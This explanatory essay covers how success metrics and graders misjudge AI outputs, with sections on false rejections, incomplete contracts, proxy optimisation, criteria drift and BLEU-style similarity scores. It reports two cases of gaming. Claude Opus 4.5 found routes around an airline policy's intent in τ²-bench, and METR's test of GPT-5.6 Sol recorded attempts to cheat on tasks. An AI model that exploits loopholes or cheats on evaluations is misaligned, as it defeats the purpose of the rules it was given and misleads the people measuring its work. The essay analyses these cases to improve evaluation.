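# Specifying success for complex tasks, and why narrow metrics misjudge new correct answers

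## What is a success metric, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

A success metric is a rule for scoring a piece of work. In artificial intelligence, the work is a system's output, such as an answer to a mathematics question, a computer program, a summary of a legal file, or a flight reservation. Developers use the scores to compare systems and to train them to produce more of whatever scored well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce far more output than people could read, so programs or other models do much of the scoring.

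The score stands in for a person's judgement of whether the work did what they wanted. For long division, it does this almost perfectly. For a research report or a repair to a large program, many different outputs would be good and nobody can list them all, so the people who build the metric use something narrower, such as one known answer, a set of tests, or similarity to earlier work. A narrow metric can pass bad work or fail good work, especially work that is correct in a way the metric's builders never thought of.

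### Criterion, metric and grader

Suppose a teacher asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and would accept any answer that gives the right number. This is her success criterion, which means what the person setting the task would count as success, even if nobody has written it down. To score a thousand answers quickly, she stores "1/2" as the reference answer, a known good output to compare new ones with. Her metric gives one point if an answer matches the reference character for character, and zero otherwise. The program that makes the comparison is the grader. A student writes "0.5" and scores zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in AI training, uses the same pair of answers to show how a grader can go wrong.

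The program applied its rule exactly, but the metric was wrong because it required the right characters when the teacher wanted the right number. The program that applies a metric can also be faulty. If the metric awarded a point for any expression equal to one half, but the program crashed whenever a full stop followed the answer, only the program would need fixing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four answer checkers, counts the cases in which a checker returned no verdict separately from those in which it returned a wrong one, because the two defects need different fixes.

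Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinctions in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, calling them evaluation criterion, metric and evaluator. Their evaluator is always a person or an AI system, whereas a grader can also be an ordinary program. They warn that practitioners confuse the criterion with the metric. Someone who defines "correct" as "matches the answer key" can no longer ask whether the answer key is any good.

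*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide published in January 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides graders into programs, AI models and people. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid work that departs from the expected pattern. AI models handle free-form text better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Human experts are the standard for judging the other graders, but they are slow and expensive.

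The simplest metric to automate is exact match with a predefined answer. Anthropic recommends it in its developer documentation for clear-cut categories, such as labelling tweets positive, negative or neutral. For code, the usual metric is a test suite, a set of small checks that run the submitted program and inspect its behaviour. A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria for one task. For a customer-service reply, the criteria might include whether it explains the resolution clearly and whether it is based on the company's written policy.

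A metric's score also depends on which part of the work it covers. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent, a system that acts through software tools over many steps. The agent may finish with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If there is no reservation, a metric applied to the message would pass the work and a metric applied to the database would fail it.

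### The two errors

An output either meets the success criterion or fails it, and the grader either accepts or rejects it. That gives four cases.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Output is incorrect** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Much of the technical literature calls a false rejection a false negative and a false acceptance a false positive. An output that scores well on the metric but fails the success criterion is an exploit, whether the system produced it by accident or after long training.

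The score of zero for "0.5" is a false rejection, and a careless repair can replace it with a false acceptance. A common repair compares the answers as numbers and allows a small difference for rounding. A checker in Xin's audit does this with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. It rejects an answer that is off by one if the reference answer is below 10,000, but accepts it if the reference answer is 10,000 or more, so it marks 10,001 as correct when the reference answer is 10,000.

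An output's place in the table also depends on what the person setting the task wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is correct if that person wanted only the final number, but an error if they wanted valid reasoning.

The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects, written P(rejected | correct), where the bar means "given that the output is". The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts, P(accepted | incorrect). It is easy to choose the wrong denominator, which for each rate is the total of one row of the table. Many papers instead report recall, the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, which equals one minus the false rejection rate.

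People discussing these errors often cite a different figure, P(correct | rejected), which is the share of rejected outputs that were correct. Its denominator is the total of the right-hand column, and it can change a lot even when the grader does not. For example, suppose a grader that rejects 15% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of incorrect ones scores 1,000 outputs from a strong system and 1,000 from a weak one.

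| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 800 | 200 |
| Correct outputs rejected (15%) | 120 | 30 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected (90%) | 180 | 720 |
| All rejected outputs | 300 | 750 |
| Share of rejected outputs that were correct | 40% | 4% |

In general, if *c* is the share of outputs that are correct, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate, then

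P(correct | rejected) = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)).

As the system improves, a smaller share of its outputs are wrong, so correct outputs make up a larger share of what the grader rejects. The 40% in the table therefore depends on both the strong system's accuracy and the grader's errors.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and a separate study in which rule-based mathematics checkers had an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, meaning they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. These figures need not conflict, because the first is a share of rejected responses and the second is a share of correct answers. For example, a grader that rejects a tenth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one would produce the 38.5% if about 86% of the answers it scored were correct. To calculate the false rejection rate, an auditor needs to know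 how many correct answers the grader accepted as well as how many it rejected.

### Three kinds of unexpected correct output

False rejections differ in how far the rejected output is from what the metric's builders expected. An equivalent form is the expected answer written in different notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

An alternative solution meets the success criterion in a different way that is known or at least foreseeable. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for command-line work, that found tests that could reject such solutions. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, an agent can fail by saving a working script elsewhere, which any careful reviewer could have predicted.

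A new answer is a valid output of a kind that the metric's designers did not foresee. The same guide describes a possible example, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic judges that it came up with a better solution for the user. This was a false rejection if success means the best result for the traveller, but the grader was right if the airline set the task and meant its policy to rule out such workarounds.

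Here, "new" means new to the people who built the metric. A method that is routine in one field can be new to builders from another. Once they have seen it and adjusted their tests, it counts as an alternative solution in the next version of the metric.

Evidence about one of these kinds does not automatically apply to the others, partly because researchers have to collect it in different ways. Xin rewrites reference answers by rules that preserve their mathematical meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is then provably an error, so no human needs to judge it. This works because a computer can generate equivalent forms from the reference answer alone. Collecting alternative solutions requires an expert who can think of them. Researchers can't collect new answers in advance, because any answer they could list beforehand would be one that somebody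 had already foreseen.

Xin therefore claims to measure only formatting and equivalence problems, and treats the result as a lower bound on false rejections of real model outputs. A checker could accept every rewriting of "1/2" and still fail a sound program for saving its file in the wrong folder. Better number parsing would not prevent that failure, and a low error rate on rewritten answers gives little reason to expect a low one on unforeseen kinds of answers.

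### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Success is easier to define for some tasks than for others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that the alignment researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on correct answers. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about an output, as they might about what a research paper implies. Most tasks fall somewhere in between. Anthropic in effect advises test builders to make their tasks crisp, because it says a good task is one on which two domain experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

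A fuzzy task can be easy to check. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise one at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, as a fuzzy skill that his team does not know how to evaluate reliably. *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead uses "fuzzy" for any task that is hard to evaluate, which would exclude recognising a bus.

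A crisp task can still have a bad metric. Whether a proof is valid is a very crisp question, but a grader that accepts only proofs that match the one in the textbook will reject every other valid proof. For fuzzy tasks, experts may also disagree about which row of the error table an output belongs in, so any false rejection rate may depend on a disputed judgement of which outputs were correct.

The distinction also differs from Carro and colleagues' distinction between closed-ended tasks, in which the system picks from a fixed set of options, and open-ended tasks, in which it generates its own output. Writing a program to a precise specification, for example, is both open-ended and crisp. New answers are possible only in open-ended tasks, because closed-ended tasks fix the options in advance.

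### Metrics in training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. The policy is the rule the system uses to turn an input into an output. For a language model, the policy is the model itself in its current state.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward, typically by comparing a final answer with a reference or running a program against a test suite. Earlier methods instead used a separate model trained on human preferences. Researchers call the automatic check a verifier. Its reward is usually one or zero, so "0.5" on the coin question would earn the same zero as "7". Marking correct answers wrong in this way can slow learning when it happens throughout training.

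Goodhart's law warns against this use of metrics. As quoted by Carro and colleagues, it states, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Writers on AI usually cite it for false acceptance, in which a system under pressure to score well finds exploits that raise its score without improving its work. False rejection can occur without that pressure, since the teacher's metric failed "0.5" before anyone trained on it. Training then pushes a system away from valid outputs that the grader does not recognise. On the coin question, the system would merely learn to write "1/2", but on a task with many good answers, it would be pushed towards the reference answer over the others.

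## Why is it hard to write down everything that counts as success?

The teacher with the coin question could write out her full success criterion, because any expression equal to one half is correct. Few tasks can be specified so completely. People leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. They recognise good work by signs they cannot put into words, they have not decided how much of one benefit they would give up for another, and they often find out what they want only by looking at an attempt. A longer list of requirements would catch many of the forgotten conditions but do little about the other difficulties.

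### Conditions too obvious to state

Suppose a grocer promises a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use a contract like this to show how much an agreement can leave out while looking complete. Nobody expects the grocer to pay for rotten peas, or the farmer to deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop. A grader that applied only the written words would pass a farmer who delivered rotten peas on Tuesday, which is a false acceptance. It would also fail a farmer who lost his crop to the hurricane, although both parties would have excused him.

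Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When people put the robot to work, a vase stands in its path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but that wouldn't cover the laptop, wet paint or sleeping dog that might be in the next room.

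A human mover whose contract mentioned only boxes would still walk around a vase in her path. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, her real contract includes implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Both sides know when they sign that courts and customs will supply these terms, so they can safely leave most of them out. A test suite, by contrast, applies only the terms somebody wrote down.

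### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists have recognised for decades that people can hardly ever write a complete contingent contract, meaning one that fixes the reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for this with reasons why AI designers fail to specify rewards completely.

| Why contracts stay incomplete | The parallel in AI rewards |
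|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Designing a fuller reward costs too much |
| No court could observe or verify a condition at reasonable cost | No known technique lets a system learn the condition |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
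| The parties leave a court to fill the gaps | Designers leave a third party to fill the gaps |

Parties to a contract also leave terms out for strategic reasons, such as hiding what they know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this applies less obviously to reward design, since designers do not bargain with their machines. They conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

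The last two rows of the table describe gaps that people leave on purpose. Someone who does not yet know what good solutions will look like may do better to leave a question to a later reviewer than to settle it wrongly in code. This applies especially to new answers, because the person writing the metric knows least about them.

The analogy is imperfect because a human contractor has her own interests, whereas an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle. Their interests conflict only when the reward differs from what the designer wants, and then the system may earn a high reward while serving the designer badly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can consult a community's norms, much as the mover does. They consider building one fixed set of norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Their 2018 argument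 is by analogy, and they offer no experiment to support it.

### Trade-offs nobody has priced

A designer who penalizes a robot for breaking vases must still decide how large the penalty should be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a deadline that the robot can meet only by breaking a vase. They also imagine that the robot is moving boxes of medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about a vase. Then they suppose that the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. To cover these cases, the designer would have to state in advance how to weigh the vase, delay, injury and sacrilege against one another. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible does not help, because sometimes the robot should break the vase.

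Rewarding only some of the outcomes that matter can also do harm. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' standardised test scores. She has a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching, even though it ignores the test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that AI designers should sometimes weaken or drop the reward for an easily measured outcome when they cannot reward the other outcomes that matter.

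### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when this neglect leaves a person worse off than before. In their model, a state of the world *s* consists of *L* attributes, such as the accuracy and clarity of a written report, and the person cares about all of them. A proxy is a metric that a system tries to maximise in place of what the person wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the following.

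- The person's utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the constraint function *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and rises with each of those.
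- The system moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

They first prove that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when disaster will follow. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* to the person is compact. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state stays in that set. If the condition holds, then for every *u*, however low, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will drive utility to *u* or below, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is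 low enough. Conversely, they prove that if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a system can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Suppose a system has 16 hours to spend on a report. One hour of work on accuracy earns 0 points and every doubling adds a point, so half an hour earns −1, 2 hours earn 1, 4 hours earn 2 and 8 hours earn 3. Clarity follows the same rule. If *a* and *c* are the points for accuracy and clarity, the report's utility is *U* = *a* + *c*, but the proxy counts only *a*. The time limit is 2^*a* + 2^*c* ≤ 16.

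| Hours on accuracy | Hours on clarity | Accuracy (the proxy) | Clarity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| 14 | 2 | 3.81 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| 15.75 | 0.25 | 3.98 | −2.00 | 1.98 |
| 15.98 | 0.016 (about a minute) | 4.00 | −6.00 | −2.00 |

Suppose the system starts with 4 hours each on accuracy and clarity, and first uses up the 8 spare hours, which raises utility. After that, any more time for accuracy has to come from clarity. Accuracy can never score more than 4 points, but clarity's score falls without limit as its share of the time approaches zero, so utility can also fall without limit.

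The best plan is to spend 8 hours on each, which gives a utility of 6. It earns only 3 points on the proxy, so with a pass mark of 3.5 the best possible report would fail and one with a minute's work on clarity would pass. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result about falling utility and do not discuss pass marks, but the example shows that omitting an attribute can cause false rejections as well as exploits.

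Each assumption can fail in practice. If an editor insists on at least 2 hours for clarity, optimisation stops at a utility of 4.81, which is better than the start. Attributes may also help each other, as when checking a fact leads a writer to a clearer sentence, whereas in the model they compete once resources run out. And a system that optimises weakly may stop after using the spare hours, before it does any damage, though this can be relied on less as systems improve.

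The model also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the system is free to change any attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system leaves all omitted attributes as they were, a suitable proxy gives real gains. In the example, the system would stop at 12 hours and 4 hours. They also show that a person can gain by repeatedly revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Both remedies are hard to apply. The first, for instance, requires the system to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has mentioned to it.

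Adding too much to a proxy can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate step as well as a large one for the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal is followed by a long period without reward, so the system can earn a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. A designer who gives partial credit for useful progress may therefore get a system that never reaches the goal.

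### Criteria that change during grading

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a person knows what they want but cannot write all of it down. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed that people's criteria changed as they tried to write them down. The nine participants, industry practitioners who used language models in their work, evaluated lists of entities, such as companies, that a model had found in tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several small checks for each, and picked the checks that best matched the participants' thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

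Some participants held criteria they had not put into words. They all wanted no hashtags in the output, but they meant different things by it. One wanted Nike left off the list if the tweet had said "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both a program that checked for the hash character, which suited only the second participant. More grading would not have helped, because every candidate program used the same interpretation. One participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it", which Shankar and colleagues compare to a US Supreme Court justice's 1964 remark about obscenity.

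The study's main finding, called criteria drift, is that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes the criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by rejecting any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad.

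Participants may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised that a list with one stray word still served their purpose, in which case their original rule had been rejecting good lists. Or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could produce. Shankar and colleagues observed that participants adjusted criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is consistent with either explanation. Anyone who calculates a false rejection rate from such grades will get a different answer depending on whether they use the early or late grades.

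Nine people working on one task cannot show how common drift is. Eight of the nine also said that EvalGen's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, so people can foresee a good deal of what they will count as success. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were reacting to the particular outputs in front of them, but they did not run longer sessions to test this. They point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work. The difficulty is greatest for a new kind of answer, because the graders had seen nothing like it when they settled their criteria.

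### The airline ticket

The solution that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench relied on a gap in the airline's written rules. In the benchmark's airline tasks, an AI agent deals with a simulated customer and can change reservations in a database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instructs the agent to "be helpful and always follow the policy". The grader checks the final database and, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), whether the agent gave the customer the essential information. Barres and colleagues knew that a task might have several solutions. Their reviewers ran each task and refined the instructions where they were unclear or allowed more than one solution.

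In one of the tasks, a customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark's expected answer is a refusal. But the policy also allows every passenger to change cabin, including those in basic economy, and it allows flight changes on tickets in other cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the ticket and then change the flight.

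Anthropic has described this behaviour in two different ways. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it received a failing score because nobody had anticipated this way of helping. The announcement adds that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, or exploiting a metric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a technical report on the same model, describes the solution as a loophole that produced an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". It also reports another route, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

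Every step of the upgrade was within the written rules, so we cannot choose between these descriptions by the rules alone. One could argue that the solution is fair because the customer pays the difference in fare and gets what the more expensive ticket would have given him. The airline might reply that basic economy is cheap because it is inflexible, and that passengers who can wait to upgrade until their plans change get flexibility without paying for it on their other trips. This objection is stronger against a variant in the system card, in which the model could downgrade the ticket again after changing the flight.

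Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated more explicitly that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. This is good evidence that the model could follow the rule's purpose once it was written down, but it does not establish what the original rule meant, because Anthropic added the clarification. The airline is fictional, so nobody can ask it what it intended. The benchmark's designers expected a refusal, which suggests that they wanted the flight to stay as it was, but they may not have thought of the upgrade. Whether the grader made a false rejection therefore depends on what the policy was intended to prevent, which the original wording leaves unclear.

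Gaps like this can affect comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Anthropic reports 70.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a footnote in the same document gives Opus 4.5 67.9%. On a version that Anthropic corrected, Opus 4.5 scores 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scores 77.4%. The corrections fixed several problems in the tasks and their grading, including the loopholes, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the loopholes. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was correcting a test of its own models. It submitted the corrections to the benchmark's authors and advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

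### Three scores for the same model

A single model's score can also change greatly depending on what counts as success. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model tried to cheat on some tasks, and METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

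| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is partly why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities, and the highest is far outside the range where it trusts its tasks.

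Cheating is a clearer failure than an unexpected ticket upgrade, and few people would want to pay for it. Still, the best way to score it depends on what someone wants to know. METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which makes sense for measuring how much honest work the model delivers. But this may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it properly. A reader interested in capability may reasonably want a different rule.

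### When a clear objective misleads the search

In all these cases, people struggle to state what they want. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study computer programs that imitate evolution, argue that even a clear objective can be a poor guide to reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the program bred from the networks whose robots finished nearest the goal. The other, which they call novelty search, ignored the goal and bred from the networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had.

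In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends lay close to the goal in a straight line, while the correct route led away from it at first. The search that rewarded closeness therefore scored a robot that had found the start of the correct route below one stuck in a dead end beside the goal, and kept discarding the more useful robot. It produced a robot that reached the goal in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 for novelty search.

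Lehman and Stanley removed the objective from the search, but they still judged both methods by whether a robot reached the goal. Their result is therefore evidence against rewarding apparent progress, not against having a success criterion. The task also suits novelty search. A closed maze has a limited number of places to finish, so a program that keeps trying new ones is likely to find the goal, whereas most open-ended tasks have far more outcomes that are new but useless.

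## Why can similarity to past work not identify a valid new answer?

Scoring outputs by their similarity to good past work cannot reliably distinguish a correct output that differs from that work from a wrong one, because most wrong outputs differ from it too. Similarity is still an obvious substitute when nobody can write down everything that counts as success. Professional translations, published summaries and working programs are easy to find, and a computer can compare them with new outputs quickly.

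### The shared-features argument

A metric usually scores an output using only some of its features, such as which words it shares with a reference answer. If φ(*y*) denotes those features for an output *y*, the score is *g*(φ(*y*)) for some function *g*.

If a valid output *v* and an invalid output *w* for the same task have the same features, so that φ(*v*) = φ(*w*), then *g*(φ(*v*)) = *g*(φ(*w*)), and the grader must accept both or reject both. It therefore either wrongly accepts *w* or wrongly rejects *v*. Changing *g* cannot prevent this, whether through a new threshold, a better formula or a much larger computer.

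Random verdicts do not help either. If the grader accepts outputs with these features with probability *p*, it wrongly rejects *v* with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly accepts *w* with probability *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

Now suppose the metric's builders have reference answers *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ and score each output by its similarity to the closest one:

*s*(*y*) = max over *i* of sim(*y*, *r*ᵢ).

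The grader accepts an answer *y* if its similarity score *s*(*y*) is at least some threshold *t*. A valid answer unlike any of the references might score 0.1, and so might a page of nonsense. A threshold of 0.1 or less accepts both, and a higher one rejects both. More generally, if an invalid answer scores at least as high as a valid one, any threshold that accepts the valid answer also accepts the invalid one. A near copy of a reference with one fatal mistake will often score higher than anything new.

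The argument proves that an error exists for each such pair, but it doesn't establish how many pairs there are. If they were one in a million, the metric would still be useful. We need experiments to measure how much damage they do in practice.

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an early form of the puzzle. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates replies that the soul already has the knowledge and only needs to recollect it. To demonstrate, he asks an enslaved boy with no training in geometry to find the side of a square with twice the area of a square with 2-foot sides. The boy tries 4 feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. After more questions from Socrates, he settles on the square built on the original square's diagonal, which has the required area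 of 8. The boy could recognise an answer that was new to him because he could compare its area with the required area, and this explanation doesn't depend on the theory of recollection.

### A general version

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) develops a "partition theory" and uses it to prove part of this argument for any evaluator, human or machine. All the inputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart form a cell, and the cells together form the evaluator's partition. Mahran proves that anything the evaluator computes from what it perceives has the same value throughout a cell, because identical perceptions lead to identical results.

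The lemma implies that the evaluator gives both outputs the same verdict. Mahran concludes that error is unavoidable in a remark, not in a numbered theorem, and for a slightly different case. There, the evaluator confuses two questions that have different acceptable outputs, so it applies one rule to both and misjudges some output for one of them. When two outputs answer the same question and only one is valid, the error follows from the lemma.

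Mahran's main assumption is that an evaluator's behaviour depends on an input only through its perception of that input. This rules out memory carried over from earlier inputs. If the evaluator uses random numbers, they count as part of the input. "Perception" covers every route by which an input can affect the verdict, including a database search, so the assumption excludes few graders. But because the definition is so broad, we cannot use the theory to predict which outputs a particular grader will confuse without examining that grader.

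One of Mahran's examples has twenty worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer can sort them only into ten pairs, each with one valid and one flawed solution. A longer rubric does not help if it still covers only the final answer. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning does help, because together the two judges can tell all twenty solutions apart. Mahran proves that adding an evaluator lets a group distinguish more solutions only if the new evaluator can tell apart a pair that none of the others can. Ten metrics calculated from the same word counts therefore cannot distinguish more solutions than the counts themselves can.

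Mahran's partitions are exact, whereas a real grader may find two outputs almost but not quite identical, and he leaves open how well his results extend to such cases. Information theory offers a partial answer. The mutual information of two quantities, written *I*, measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, use a standard result, the data-processing inequality, to study how much information a response shares with a reference. The same inequality applies to correctness. If *Y* is an output and *C* records whether it is correct, then

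*I*(φ(*Y*); *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

provided that the program extracting the features has no separate access to *C*. Features can lose information about correctness but cannot add any, and no later processing of the features can recover what they have lost.

### Counting words in common

The best-known similarity metric for text is BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, which a team at IBM designed for machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, start from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness by counting *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) writes the usual formula as

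BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the translation's *n*-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated phrase counts at most as many times as it appears in a single reference, so a system cannot score well by writing "the the the the". The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the reference's length and *c* the translation's.

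Suppose the reference is "the medicine lowers blood pressure in adults". The table scores three sentences of the same length, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 for each.

| Sentence | Right meaning? | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the medicine raises blood pressure in adults | No | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.49 |
| this drug reduces hypertension in grown patients | Yes | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
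| this drug worsens hypertension in grown patients | No | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

The sentence that reverses the meaning scores far above the correct paraphrase. A metric could correct that mistake by giving more weight to verbs. But the last two sentences each share only the word "in" with the reference, so no formula based on these counts can distinguish them.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole sets of translations, not single sentences. They added up the counts over the set, which lets some errors cancel out. Many programs also use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. Smoothing would raise the last two scores in the table equally.

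ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a similar family of metrics, often used for summaries. Its simplest version measures what share of the reference's words appear in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. In the example, that series has six words for "the medicine raises…" and one word for each of the other sentences, so ROUGE-L has the same problem.

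BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and then matches words whose vectors are close. It can therefore give credit for "drug" where the reference has "medicine", and it can distinguish more sentences than BLEU can. But words with different meanings can also have close vectors. "Raises" and "lowers" often do, because they occur in much the same contexts.

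### What happened in machine translation

BLEU scores closely matched human judgments in early tests. In one, 20 people judged how well three computer systems and two humans had translated 50 Chinese sentences. Papineni and colleagues report that BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with the judges who knew only English and 0.96 with those who also knew Chinese. But with only five translators to compare, a metric could do well mainly by separating the humans from the weak machines of the time. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) cites several later reviews that found weak correlations, and one on text simplification that found some negative ones.

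By 2019 the best translation systems were much closer in quality, and BLEU had trouble ranking them. In that year's English-to-German competition, people rated Facebook's system highest, but its BLEU score was only sixth among their top seven systems. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, traced part of the trouble to the reference translations. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, a style linguists call translationese. A system that writes more natural German therefore shares fewer phrases with the reference.

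Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase the references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They compared three systems. One had learned only from pairs of human-translated sentences. The other two used extra German text, through automatic post-editing and back-translation, to produce more natural sentences.

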